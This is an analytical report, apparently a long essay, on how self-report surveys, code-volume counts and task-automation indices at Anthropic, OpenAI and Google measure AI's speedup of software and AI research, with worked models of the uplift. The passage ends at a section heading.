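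Anthropic's first survey figures come from very small groups. METR counts fewer than 20 respondents in each of the surveys in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. (A system card is the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks.) In the forum post *wunan's shortform*, wunan relays one such result, a median uplift of 2 times and a mean of more than 3 times among heavy users. In a group that small, one very high answer can account for the whole gap between the median and the mean.

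In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees about a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that it multiplied their output by 4, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic thought the real number was somewhat lower, and cited METR's finding that developers tend to overestimate their gains.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, gives one straightforward reading of the figure: Anthropic would be equally happy with its present situation or with technical employees who had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour. The gain would have to cover everything they do, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood considers such a gain very unlikely.

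Work that AI does not speed up limits the overall gain, which supports Redwood's doubt. If meetings take up a fifth of a researcher's week, everything else must go 16 times as fast for a fourfold gain overall, and if they take up a quarter, no speedup of the rest is enough. Inc. Russia reports from company data that Anthropic's technical staff spent 16% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Employees could get past this limit by moving to work that AI speeds up, but only if more of that work can make up for less of everything else.

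A month after the Mythos poll, Anthropic surveyed its staff again, and 27% said Claude had made them more productive. A further 20% said their work had shifted from doing tasks themselves to managing several copies of the model. In the March poll, at least half of the 130 respondents had estimated a gain of 4 times or more. Most of the company is very unlikely to have stopped benefiting within a month. The April survey may have reached more people outside technical teams, who make up 44% of staff. It also let people describe changes in their own words, which will produce fewer mentions of productivity than asking for a multiplier.

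The highest figure, an average of about 12 times from October 2026, comes from informal polls on the company's Slack. The Indian Express reports that this was double the answer for Claude Mythos 5, so the earlier figure must have been about 6 times.

The figures 2, 4, 6 and 12 are hard to read as a trend because the first is the median for a small group of heavy users, the second is the median for 130 employees, and the last is an average for people with access to a particular internal model. Staff who get early access to a new model may also be the ones who can use it best. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now and imagine doing them all without AI. Their answers would then give the uplift on new tasks, which tends to exceed the gain in value.

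### Can the 2025 trial correct these answers?

In 2025, METR measured how far developers misjudged their speed. One could try to use that measurement to correct the 12, but two equally simple corrections give very different results.

The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought that tasks took 80% as long with AI as without it, but the tasks actually took 119% as long. Staff who report being 12 times as fast with AI are estimating that tasks take about 8% as long. If they underestimate the time by the same 39 percentage points, the true figure is 47% and the speed uplift is about 2.1. If they instead underestimate it by the same factor, 119/80 ≈ 1.49, the true figure is 12% and the uplift is about 8.

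The trial gives no reason to prefer one correction over the other, because it covered a single period in which AI had a small effect, and the two methods give similar answers when effects are small. The trial is good evidence that people can badly misjudge their own speed, but it is not a reliable basis for converting self-reported speedups into actual ones.

### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

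OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would sacrifice for three months to keep their access to advanced coding agents, rather than asking them for a multiplier. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a median answer of 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power.

People may find a trade-off easier to judge than an imaginary month without AI, because research teams do compete for staff and computing power. But converting the answer into uplift requires an assumption about how research output depends on those resources. If 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, and output is proportional to headcount, then agents multiply output by 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67.

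That ignores the second half of the answer. The researchers were less willing to part with computing power than with colleagues, which suggests they see computing power as the tighter limit. A common way to model this is to write output as *u* × *L*^*a* × *C*^(1 − *a*), where *L* is headcount, *C* is computing power, *a* is the importance of headcount and *u* is the multiplier from agents, with *L* and *C* both equal to 1 before any sacrifice. If the median researcher is indifferent to both trades, then:

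*u* × 0.6^*a* = 1

*u* × 0.7^(1 − *a*) = 1

The solution is *a* ≈ 0.41 and *u* ≈ 1.23. The same two medians therefore imply an uplift of 1.67 or 1.23, depending on whether the model includes computing power. Both calculations treat the median answers as one person's considered view, so neither number is a finding about OpenAI. They also assume that a team without advanced agents would have no AI at all. If the team could use older agents instead, the uplift relative to no AI would be higher.

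In another poll, OpenAI asked researchers to choose between its newest internal model and the help of a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 preferred the newest model, but the poll does not show how strongly. If such an engineer would add as much as the researcher produces alone, this preference implies that the newest model at least doubles the researcher's output, which is more than either calculation from the other survey. But an engineer who needs time to learn the project may add much less over a few months.

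OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and said that models had helped to carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them credited it with key insights, Infobae reports. A question about giving up staff or computing power does not separate help with ideas from faster coding.

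### Different questions, different units

| Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 349 technical workers, early 2026 | Value of their work compared with no AI | Median 1.4 to 2 times |
| The same 349 workers | Speed on their tasks compared with no AI | Median 3 times |
| 130 Anthropic staff, March 2026 | Output with Claude Mythos Preview | Median 4 times |
| Anthropic staff, April 2026 | How their work had changed | 27% said Claude made them more productive |
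| Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model, October 2026 | Productivity compared with no AI | About 12 times on average |
| 101 OpenAI research staff, 2026 | What their team would give up for three months to keep coding agents | Median 40% of headcount or 30% of computing power |
| 28 OpenAI researchers, 2026 | Newest model, or an engineer plus a 2024 model | 27 chose the newest model |

Even someone with perfect self-knowledge would answer these questions with different numbers for the same gain from AI. METR's engineer whose pull requests go five times as fast would say that AI makes their current work 3 times as fast and the value of their work 2.24 times as high. A team of such engineers would give up as much as 55% of its staff to keep AI (1 − 1/2.24), if its output is proportional to headcount.

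Converting published survey answers back into a productivity gain requires knowing how people have changed their work and what limits a team's output. By the same headcount arithmetic, Anthropic's 12-times figure would imply a willingness to give up 92% of staff, compared with the 40% that OpenAI's researchers chose. Most of that gap may come from differences between the survey questions, because someone can feel 12 times as productive at their own work without believing that one-twelfth of the team could do the whole team's job.

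Unusually, METR asked the same people both kinds of question in its survey. The median respondent would give up 29% of salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this broadly consistent with the reported gains in value, but calls the evidence weak. Claude estimated the salaries from each person's employer and location, and some respondents offered more than they earned. Employees are also poor judges of what they would pay for a tool that mainly benefits their employer, so METR suggests asking what the employer would accept instead. OpenAI's question is closer to that because the trade-off involves the team's resources rather than the employee's own pay.

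### METR's criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

Surveys matter more when a company uses them to argue that its models are safe. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, would lead to a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6.

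METR reviewed this part of the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions, and cited its earlier work on how poorly people estimate such effects. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one respondent's unanswered question as a negative response.

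A single answer can matter in a small survey, and even a unanimous result leaves a lot of room for doubt. Suppose 16 randomly chosen employees all say that a model cannot do a certain kind of research. At the 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with up to 17% of all employees holding the opposite view. If the few who disagree know the model best, their opinion might deserve the most weight.

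Readers of the risk report could not have found the error themselves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including the survey, and gave only a summary of the results.

METR objected to Anthropic's overall argument, not just the survey's quality. Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research, and METR replied that AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, long before then. Even if everyone surveyed correctly said that Claude could not replace a researcher, that would not rule out such a speedup.

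METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a separate reply to the review. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote the updated review to cover those changes, but it advises readers to use the original. Anthropic later accepted part of the general criticism, saying, for example, that the fourfold figure from its March poll was probably too high. After METR's wider assessment in November, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating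 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, depended much less on a summary of staff opinion because METR received a private version of the report and extensive other internal data.

### The case for asking anyway

METR recommends that AI companies run more surveys, despite the flaws it has found in them. Surveys are cheap, they can cover many kinds of work, and a company can run one internally without making anyone give up AI. This last advantage matters more as trials lose their control groups. Surveys can also address value directly, which timing a task cannot.

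Self-reports are more useful when they are repeated. If people always overstate their gains by the same factor, that factor cancels when one survey's result is divided by another's. A rise from 6 to 12 times would then be a real doubling, even if both numbers were far too high. This works only if the wording, the group of respondents and the factor of error all stay the same. Anthropic's polls don't clearly meet any of these conditions, and METR's figures for 2025 and 2026 come from a single survey in which people had to remember the earlier year.

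METR suggests that companies define the quantity they are measuring more carefully, ask about value instead of speed, and survey enough people. It also suggests asking managers or researchers who study productivity, since they may judge the gains more soberly than employees who use the tools. Managers see what a team delivers, though they may know less about which parts of the work AI did.

Two of METR's ideas for its own future surveys would give respondents a reason to be accurate. The first is to take away some respondents' AI access for a month, with a known probability, so that the question about giving up AI has real consequences. The second is to survey the same participants each year and compare their forecasts with their later reports. In early 2026, the median respondent predicted a value uplift of 2.5 times for March 2027. A follow-up could show whether people's forecasts match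 their later impressions, but checking those impressions against actual output would still require some of them to work without AI.

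## Counting code: Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

Software companies keep a record of every change to their code, so they can count output without surveying employees about their productivity. Google publishes the share of its new code that AI writes, OpenAI publishes the growth in code per person, and Anthropic publishes both.

### What each company counts

Google has put the AI-written share of its new code at 25%, then 50%, then 75%. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, gave the first figure in October 2024, when he said that AI generated more than a quarter of new code, which engineers then accepted. In April 2025 he described the same figure as the share of checked-in code that involves people accepting AI suggestions. If an engineer accepts one suggested line in a 100-line change, one line counts as AI-written under the first description, but all 100 could count under the second.

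Google's own researchers used a more exact definition in June 2024. They divided the characters that engineers accepted from AI suggestions by those characters plus the ones engineers typed, ignoring pasted text. By that definition, the share was already 50%, four months before Pichai announced 25%. Google does not disclose whether its headline figures count characters, lines or whole changes, or how it counts code that an engineer accepts and then rewrites. Part of the rise from 25% to 75% could come from a change in what Google counts.

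Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the share of lines merged into production code that the company can attribute to Claude. That share rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its attribution system has gaps and some of the remaining lines were auto-generated rather than typed by a person. The company's leaders have separately estimated 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. The Decoder used the higher number in its headline. Anthropic doesn't say whether a line that Claude drafted and an engineer then changed counts as Claude's.

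Anthropic reports an eightfold rise in merged code per engineer per day, but it gives the baseline as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another. Output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so including 2025 would raise the baseline and shrink the multiple. The figure divides merged code by the number of active contributors, which, according to Kwa, means everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. Kwa also points out that 8 is an average and does not describe the median contributor. If nine of ten engineers merged 3 times as much code as before and the other merged 53 times as much, the average would be 8.

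In September 2026, OpenAI charted its own increase, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* describes as a several-fold rise, compared with before 2025, in code shipped per active contributor across the company. OpenAI presents this as evidence that researchers are writing more code, but a company-wide figure also covers people who build products. In its notes on method, OpenAI defines "researcher" broadly, as any member of the research organisation, and does not define an active contributor or a unit of code. OpenAI warns that code is easy to count but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how closely the amount of code tracks research progress.

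| Figure | What goes into the count | Denominator | AI code that people later edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 75% | AI-generated code that engineers accept | New code, unit not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic, over 80% | Lines attributed to Claude | All lines merged into production | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic, 8 times | All merged lines, whoever wrote them | Contributors active in the past year | Makes no difference |
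| OpenAI, "several-fold" | All code shipped, unit not disclosed | Active contributors, not defined | Makes no difference |

Outsiders can check a small part of OpenAI's work because the code of its agent Codex is public. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had language models estimate how long an experienced developer would need to make the merged changes without AI. By these estimates, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing fraction of days. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. Like METR's uplift on new tasks, the estimates use the new basket of tasks.

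### From a share of code to a faster week

The share of code written by AI does not measure how much time AI saves. Suppose AI writes a fraction *p* of the lines that a company would have written anyway, and that requesting and checking an AI-written line takes *r* times as long as writing it by hand. The hand-written lines then take 1 − *p* of the old coding time and the AI-written lines take *pr* of it, so coding speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *pr*).

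If AI writes 75% of a company's code (*p* = 75%), coding goes 4 times as fast when checking takes no time, 1.6 times as fast when checking a line takes half as long as writing it, and no faster when checking takes just as long. If checking takes 20% longer than writing, coding slows to 0.87 times its speed without AI.

The formula also assumes that the total amount of code stays the same, which is clearly false at Anthropic. If engineers merge 8 times as much code as before and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times as much as they used to merge in total. Engineers probably don't type more code now than they did before Claude, especially since one of them told colleagues that they had written none for about five months. Much of that 20% is probably auto-generated code, or code by Claude that the attribution system missed.

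Getting from faster coding to a faster week requires the formula from the earlier example of a researcher who spends half the week coding. It is called Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning about computers with several processors. If a fixed set of tasks takes *T* hours without AI, the same tasks with AI take (1 − *c*)*T* hours of other work and *cT*/*s* hours of coding, where *c* is coding's share of the old time and *s* is its speedup. Dividing the old total by the new one gives:

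speedup = *T* / ((1 − *c*)*T* + *cT*/*s*) = 1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*)

As *s* grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1 / (1 − *c*).

An engineer might spend 40% of the week coding, 10% reviewing colleagues' code and 50% on everything else. If AI writes 75% of the code, and checking a line takes half as long as writing it, coding goes 1.6 times as fast. A week's work then takes 0.6 + 0.4/1.6 = 0.85 of a week, a speedup of 1.18. Even if coding took no time, the speedup would be only 1.67.

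The law assumes that the other work doesn't grow. If AI-written code takes colleagues twice as long to review, review rises from 10% to 20% of the old week, total work time rises to 95% of the old week, and the speedup falls to 1.05. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as code volume has risen. It now has Claude read proposed changes before they merge, and a retrospective test found that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

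### Kwa's argument from 8 times the code

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed set of tasks, but engineers clearly do different tasks when they use AI. Kwa allows for this by inferring researcher uplift from the amount of code people produced.

Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI doesn't speed up their other work, and that they always divide their time to get the most research done. The simplest model, called Cobb-Douglas, sets the value of research at code^β × other work^(1 − β), where β is the share of time spent coding before AI. If other work stays constant and code rises by a factor of *M*, value rises by a factor of *M*^β. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, researcher uplift is √8 ≈ 2.83.

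Cobb-Douglas fixes the elasticity of substitution between code and other work at 1. Kwa compares an elasticity near zero to left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without the other, and a high elasticity to butter and margarine. For any elasticity σ other than 1, researcher uplift *U* depends on *g*, the factor by which AI raises the amount of code written per hour:

*U* = (β*g*^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ − 1))

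*M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ − 1)

With σ = 2, the first equation becomes *U* = (*g* + 1)/2 and the second becomes 8 = *g*²/*U*. Together they give *g*² = 4*g* + 4, so *g* ≈ 4.83 and *U* ≈ 2.91.

With σ = 0.5, the equations become *U* = 4*g*/(1 + √*g*)² and 8 = √(*gU*). The solution is √*g* ≈ 4.83, so *g* ≈ 23.3 and *U* ≈ 2.75.

| Elasticity of substitution | Code per hour, compared with no AI | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
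|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes because two different weeks can produce the same amount of code. In the first row, researchers code extremely fast but soon run short of ideas and results to code for, so they spend most of their time on other work. In the last row, the speedup per hour is far smaller, but code substitutes so well for other work that researchers spend almost all their time coding.

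This stability is partly luck. Kwa shows that a small change in the elasticity has no effect on the uplift when *M* is about 7.4 (*e*²), which is close to 8. If code output had risen to 30 times the baseline, elasticities of 0.5 and 2 would give uplifts of about 3.5 and 8.5. Anthropic's output per person rose from 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters, so the method may soon stop giving a narrow range.

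The share of time spent coding matters more than the elasticity. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he has substantial uncertainty about it. In the Cobb-Douglas model, a share of one third gives an uplift of exactly 2, and any smaller share gives less. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how its researchers divided their time before AI and how they divide it now. The current split would also help identify the elasticity, since the three rows of the table predict that coding now takes 17%, 50% and 83% of researchers' time.

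An uplift of 2.83 for each researcher would speed up AI research as a whole by less than that, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of research rises with researcher uplift to the power of 0.55. By this rule, research would go 1.77 times as fast, which is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the company's pace of progress.

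### Whether the new lines are worth as much as the old

All these calculations treat a line of code from 2026 as equal to a line from 2024. Anthropic staff don't entirely agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. Even if the quality is equal, line counts from the two years would not be comparable if Claude uses more lines for the same job.

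METR's 2025 trial gives a rough idea of how much longer AI-assisted code can be. Ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added 1.83 times as many lines per task when they used it (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the 8-fold increase in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, which gives an uplift of 2.1 in the Cobb-Douglas model. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. Claude was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and the newer models don't seem much wordier to him, so most of the later rise to 8 times must have another cause. But he concedes that code may become more bloated once researchers are working too fast to read it.

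AI may also speed up trivial code more than important code. Kwa models this by assuming that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. For example, if AI speeds up writing a throwaway script by a factor of 27, it speeds up writing code for a large training run by a factor of 3. This lowers the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much of the old coding was low-stakes. Also correcting for wordiness lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08, so the claim of more than 2 no longer clearly holds.

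Some of the new code comes from Cadillac tasks and is hardly useful at all. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Anthropic has a better example of extra code. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, but the drop in errors is a real benefit, and a count of lines doesn't distinguish code like this from code that is hardly useful.

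After weighing these problems, Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5 for the uplift. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure. He suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, and the Cobb-Douglas uplift would be 1.6. Rush is also more worried than Kwa about who counts as a contributor. They mostly disagree about how large the corrections should be, which nobody outside Anthropic can measure.

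Readers of the published note raised a more basic objection to the assumption that people divide their time well. Kwa reasons that researchers would not write so much code unless it were useful, so code must substitute fairly well for other work. One reader pointed out that anyone confident that code substitutes badly could instead conclude that researchers are writing too much of it. The same reader thought that most of the new code belongs to products such as Claude Code. Writing that code may make sense for a company that wants customers, but it is weak evidence about research. Writing code is also a visible way to look productive, although Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write.

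Another reader, who builds software with agents, described a team that could test product ideas much faster but found good ones about as often as before. For that team, code and ideas are closer to complements, where more of one adds little without more of the other. The most practical suggestion, from a discussion of wordiness, was to have an AI delete every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code while keeping the programs working. Comparing how much remained would replace Kwa's and Rush's guesses about wordiness with a measurement, and Anthropic has the code to do it.

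### From code to finished software

Most companies do not let researchers compare code counts with what happened to the code. One exception is a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they began using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

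The company did not reach roughly twice its earlier number of pull requests per developer until April 2026, ten months after the announcement. Throughput rose by only about 12% when a developer first adopted AI and then grew with months of use. Under the strictest controls for changes that affected everyone at once, throughput was 1.5 times its earlier level instead of twice. He and colleagues are confident that AI raised throughput, but they are not confident of the exact amount because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The company also paid for unlimited use of the tools, and the researchers regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

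By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. If AI had done that share of the work instantly and total output had stayed the same, the formula for coding speed would give a factor of 10. At Anthropic, the AI-authored share was somewhat lower, and lines of code rose eightfold. A pull request can contain any number of lines, so the two companies' increases are not directly comparable, but neither could have been estimated well from the AI-authored share alone.

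He and colleagues found that the added pull requests were larger, and a greater proportion of them were new features and bug fixes, even though a target for pull requests gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Older parts of the code barely benefited, so the gain may be smaller at a company with a lot of old software.

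Reviewers bore much of the burden of the increase. Each handled about twice as many pull requests, automated review soon covered more pull requests than human reviewers did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates at which engineers reversed or repaired merged changes stayed flat, which is reassuring about obvious faults but less so about faults that only a careful reader would notice.

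Automating code review does not necessarily remove the bottleneck. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey-based paper, found that developers who used AI to review code had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews. It also describes a more drastic response at the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review. Review would no longer limit such a company's code count, but the company would take on the risk of whatever problems reviewers used to catch.

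Pull requests are an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured software releases, a later stage, and found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. In Kwa's Cobb-Douglas model, 2.8 times the code yields 1.3 times the output only if β is about 0.25 instead of 0.5. With that exponent, Anthropic's eightfold rise would imply an uplift of 1.7. The comparison is rough because 180% is the top of a range and a release is not a research result. Teams may also put more into each release instead of releasing more often, and a count of releases would miss that gain.

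## Counting automated research: Anthropic's index and OpenAI's agent measurements

Besides writing code, AI researchers choose questions, plan experiments, watch training runs and interpret results. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published measurements of how much of this wider work AI does, and OpenAI added more in November. Both companies drew on Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists the tasks that make up AI R&D and rates how far AI has automated each one. Their measurements are therefore the best available test of whether a shared vocabulary produces comparable figures. So far the figures aren't comparable, largely because Anthropic used Epoch's rating scale and OpenAI used its categories of work.

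### Epoch's tasks and levels

Forecasters often use proxies, such as computing power or the length of programming task a model can complete, to judge how close AI is to automating research. Epoch AI argues that these proxies miss much of the job. A model that can fine-tune a small language model may still be unable to coordinate five projects with a million lines of code and no clear test of success. The task descriptions in O*NET, the database behind Tamkin and McCrory's estimate, are too vague to help. One task listed for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

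Epoch's researchers therefore wrote their own list, based on a literature review and brainstorming. It contains over 60 tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running experiments and systems, analysing results, and communicating. Each category has subcategories. Running experiments and systems, for example, covers monitoring training runs, operating hardware, and keeping the systems that serve models to users reliable. Epoch then rated each task from 0 to 5 for how much current AI automates it.

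| Level | Label | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Large chunks of the task | Direct closely, make decisions and join the pieces |
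| 4 | Leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the result |
| 5 | Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch calls its ratings quite subjective and invites others to improve them. It suggests that researchers could track the fraction of tasks that AI has automated, but that fraction depends on how finely the list divides the work. Suppose AI leads 10 of 60 tasks, or 17%. Splitting each of those 10 into three smaller tasks would raise the figure to 30 of 80, or 38%, with no change in the AI or the research. Epoch split a task when AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times, and it divided work that needs research judgement more finely because people disagree about it. These rules make the list more informative, but they don't make the tasks equally important, and Epoch proposes no weights in its post.

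The list could also become outdated as research changes. AI systems may never need to write a memo summarising results if they can share them another way, so that task could disappear without anyone automating it. Epoch adds that future AI may make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. A list of today's tasks would then miss the most important work.

### How Anthropic arrives at 26%

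Anthropic describes its measure, the R&D Automation Index, as a prototype. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on Epoch's scale. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached level 5.

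The share above 90% includes the 26%, so Claude led about a quarter of the work, collaborated on roughly two-thirds, and played a smaller part in the rest. Bloomberg's report (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*) is easy to misread as describing separate shares, which would total about 116%, because it gives the 26% and then adds that Claude "also collaborates" with staff on about 90% of their work.

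At level 4, where Claude "leads", a person still supervises, corrects course and approves the result. Anthropic seems to interpret level 5 more strictly than Epoch does. Epoch allows "little or no" human involvement in a given task. According to Mint, Anthropic's version requires the AI to notice a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person. Some work that Anthropic places at level 4 might therefore count as level 5 under Epoch's wording.

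Neither Mint nor Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains how Anthropic chose which records to examine or how much weight it gave each piece of work. Both choices could change the result considerably. If every task counts equally, a ten-minute bug fix counts as much as a month spent designing a training method. Slack messages also cover some work better than others, because a researcher thinking through an idea alone leaves few messages, while an agent that posts regular updates leaves many.

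Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Business Today reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, as well as the lack of a standard method. The records may show that Claude wrote a program but leave out the conversation in which two researchers decided what the program should do, and the rating would then overstate Claude's contribution. A good check would be to have the people who did the work rate a random sample of it, paying most attention to the line between levels 3 and 4, because the 26% depends entirely on that line.

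Small changes near the line between levels 3 and 4 can move the index a long way. Suppose that in February Claude collaborated on 90% of the work and led none of it, and that by August 26% of all the work had moved from level 3 to level 4. The index would rise from 0% to 26%, while the average level of all the work would rise by only 0.26 on a scale of 0 to 5. That average is crude, since nobody has shown that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 1 to 2. The index would also rise to 26% if Claude had gone from hardly being used to leading 26% of the work. Anthropic should publish the full distribution of levels for each month so that readers can tell these cases apart.

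The index can also rise without AI taking over any existing work. If people keep doing the same 100 units of research, and Claude adds 35 units that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude leads 35 of 135 units, or 26%. The index rises by the same amount whether the added work is valuable or consists of the Cadillac tasks that METR describes.

Ghaffary calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models, but they are weak evidence of how much it does. If the 26% were a share of human working time, AI-led work took people no time, and everything else went at its old speed, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35. The true speedup could be well below that because people spend time supervising AI-led work, or well above it because AI presumably also speeds up the much larger share of work on which it collaborates.

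### How OpenAI counts successful tasks

In its September report, OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents into Epoch's six categories, measuring it in tokens (the short pieces of text a language model produces). Output grew in every category between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January, and technical help and monitoring training runs grew notably afterwards. High-level planning remained a very small share of the total.

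That last finding is less informative than it looks, because tokens measure length. An agent can recommend abandoning a project in one sentence, while a routine data-processing program may take thousands of lines. The small share for planning is consistent with OpenAI's description of its research, in which people still make the important decisions, but it does not rule out that agents influence those decisions.

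OpenAI estimated how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them, rather than rating the work from 0 to 5. It grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person, and an AI agent classified the outcomes. OpenAI reported that success rates generally rose from January to July, but that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

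The November report focuses on tasks that agents complete on their own. OpenAI estimates that between March and October the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These numbers aren't directly comparable with a success rate that allows interventions. If agents succeed at 60% of tasks but need help with half of those successes, they complete only 30% on their own.

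The success rate also depends on which tasks the classifier can judge, because OpenAI's September charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, the outcome is uncertain for 40, and they complete 46% of the other 60, or about 28. The true success rate for all 100 could then be anywhere from about 28% to 68%. Work that appears complete can also contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes.

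Success varies greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI reports rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing software to serve models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. TechRadar lists rates for broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

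With differences this large, a change in what researchers delegate can move the overall rate even if the agents stay the same. OpenAI warns that the mix of delegated tasks did change as models improved, and that this may explain part of the rise. An invented example shows how much it could explain:

| | Coding tasks | Success | Monitoring tasks | Success | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 80 | 15% | 20 | 55% | 23% |
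| October | 40 | 25% | 60 | 60% | 46% |
| October agents, March tasks | 80 | 25% | 20 | 60% | 32% |

The overall rate rises by 23 percentage points, which doubles it, as OpenAI's rate doubled for tasks of two to four hours. If the mix of tasks had stayed as it was in March, the rate would have risen by 9 points. The other 14 points come from researchers giving agents more of the monitoring work, which agents already did well. The same problem arises in measuring speed uplift, where one has to choose between old and new tasks. OpenAI already sorts tasks by kind, so it could publish a rate for a fixed mix of tasks.

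The mix could also have shifted toward harder tasks of the same length, if researchers came to trust their agents more. The published rise would then understate how much the agents have improved. OpenAI says its researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. Grouping tasks by length controls for part of this change, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

### Counting the hours that agents run

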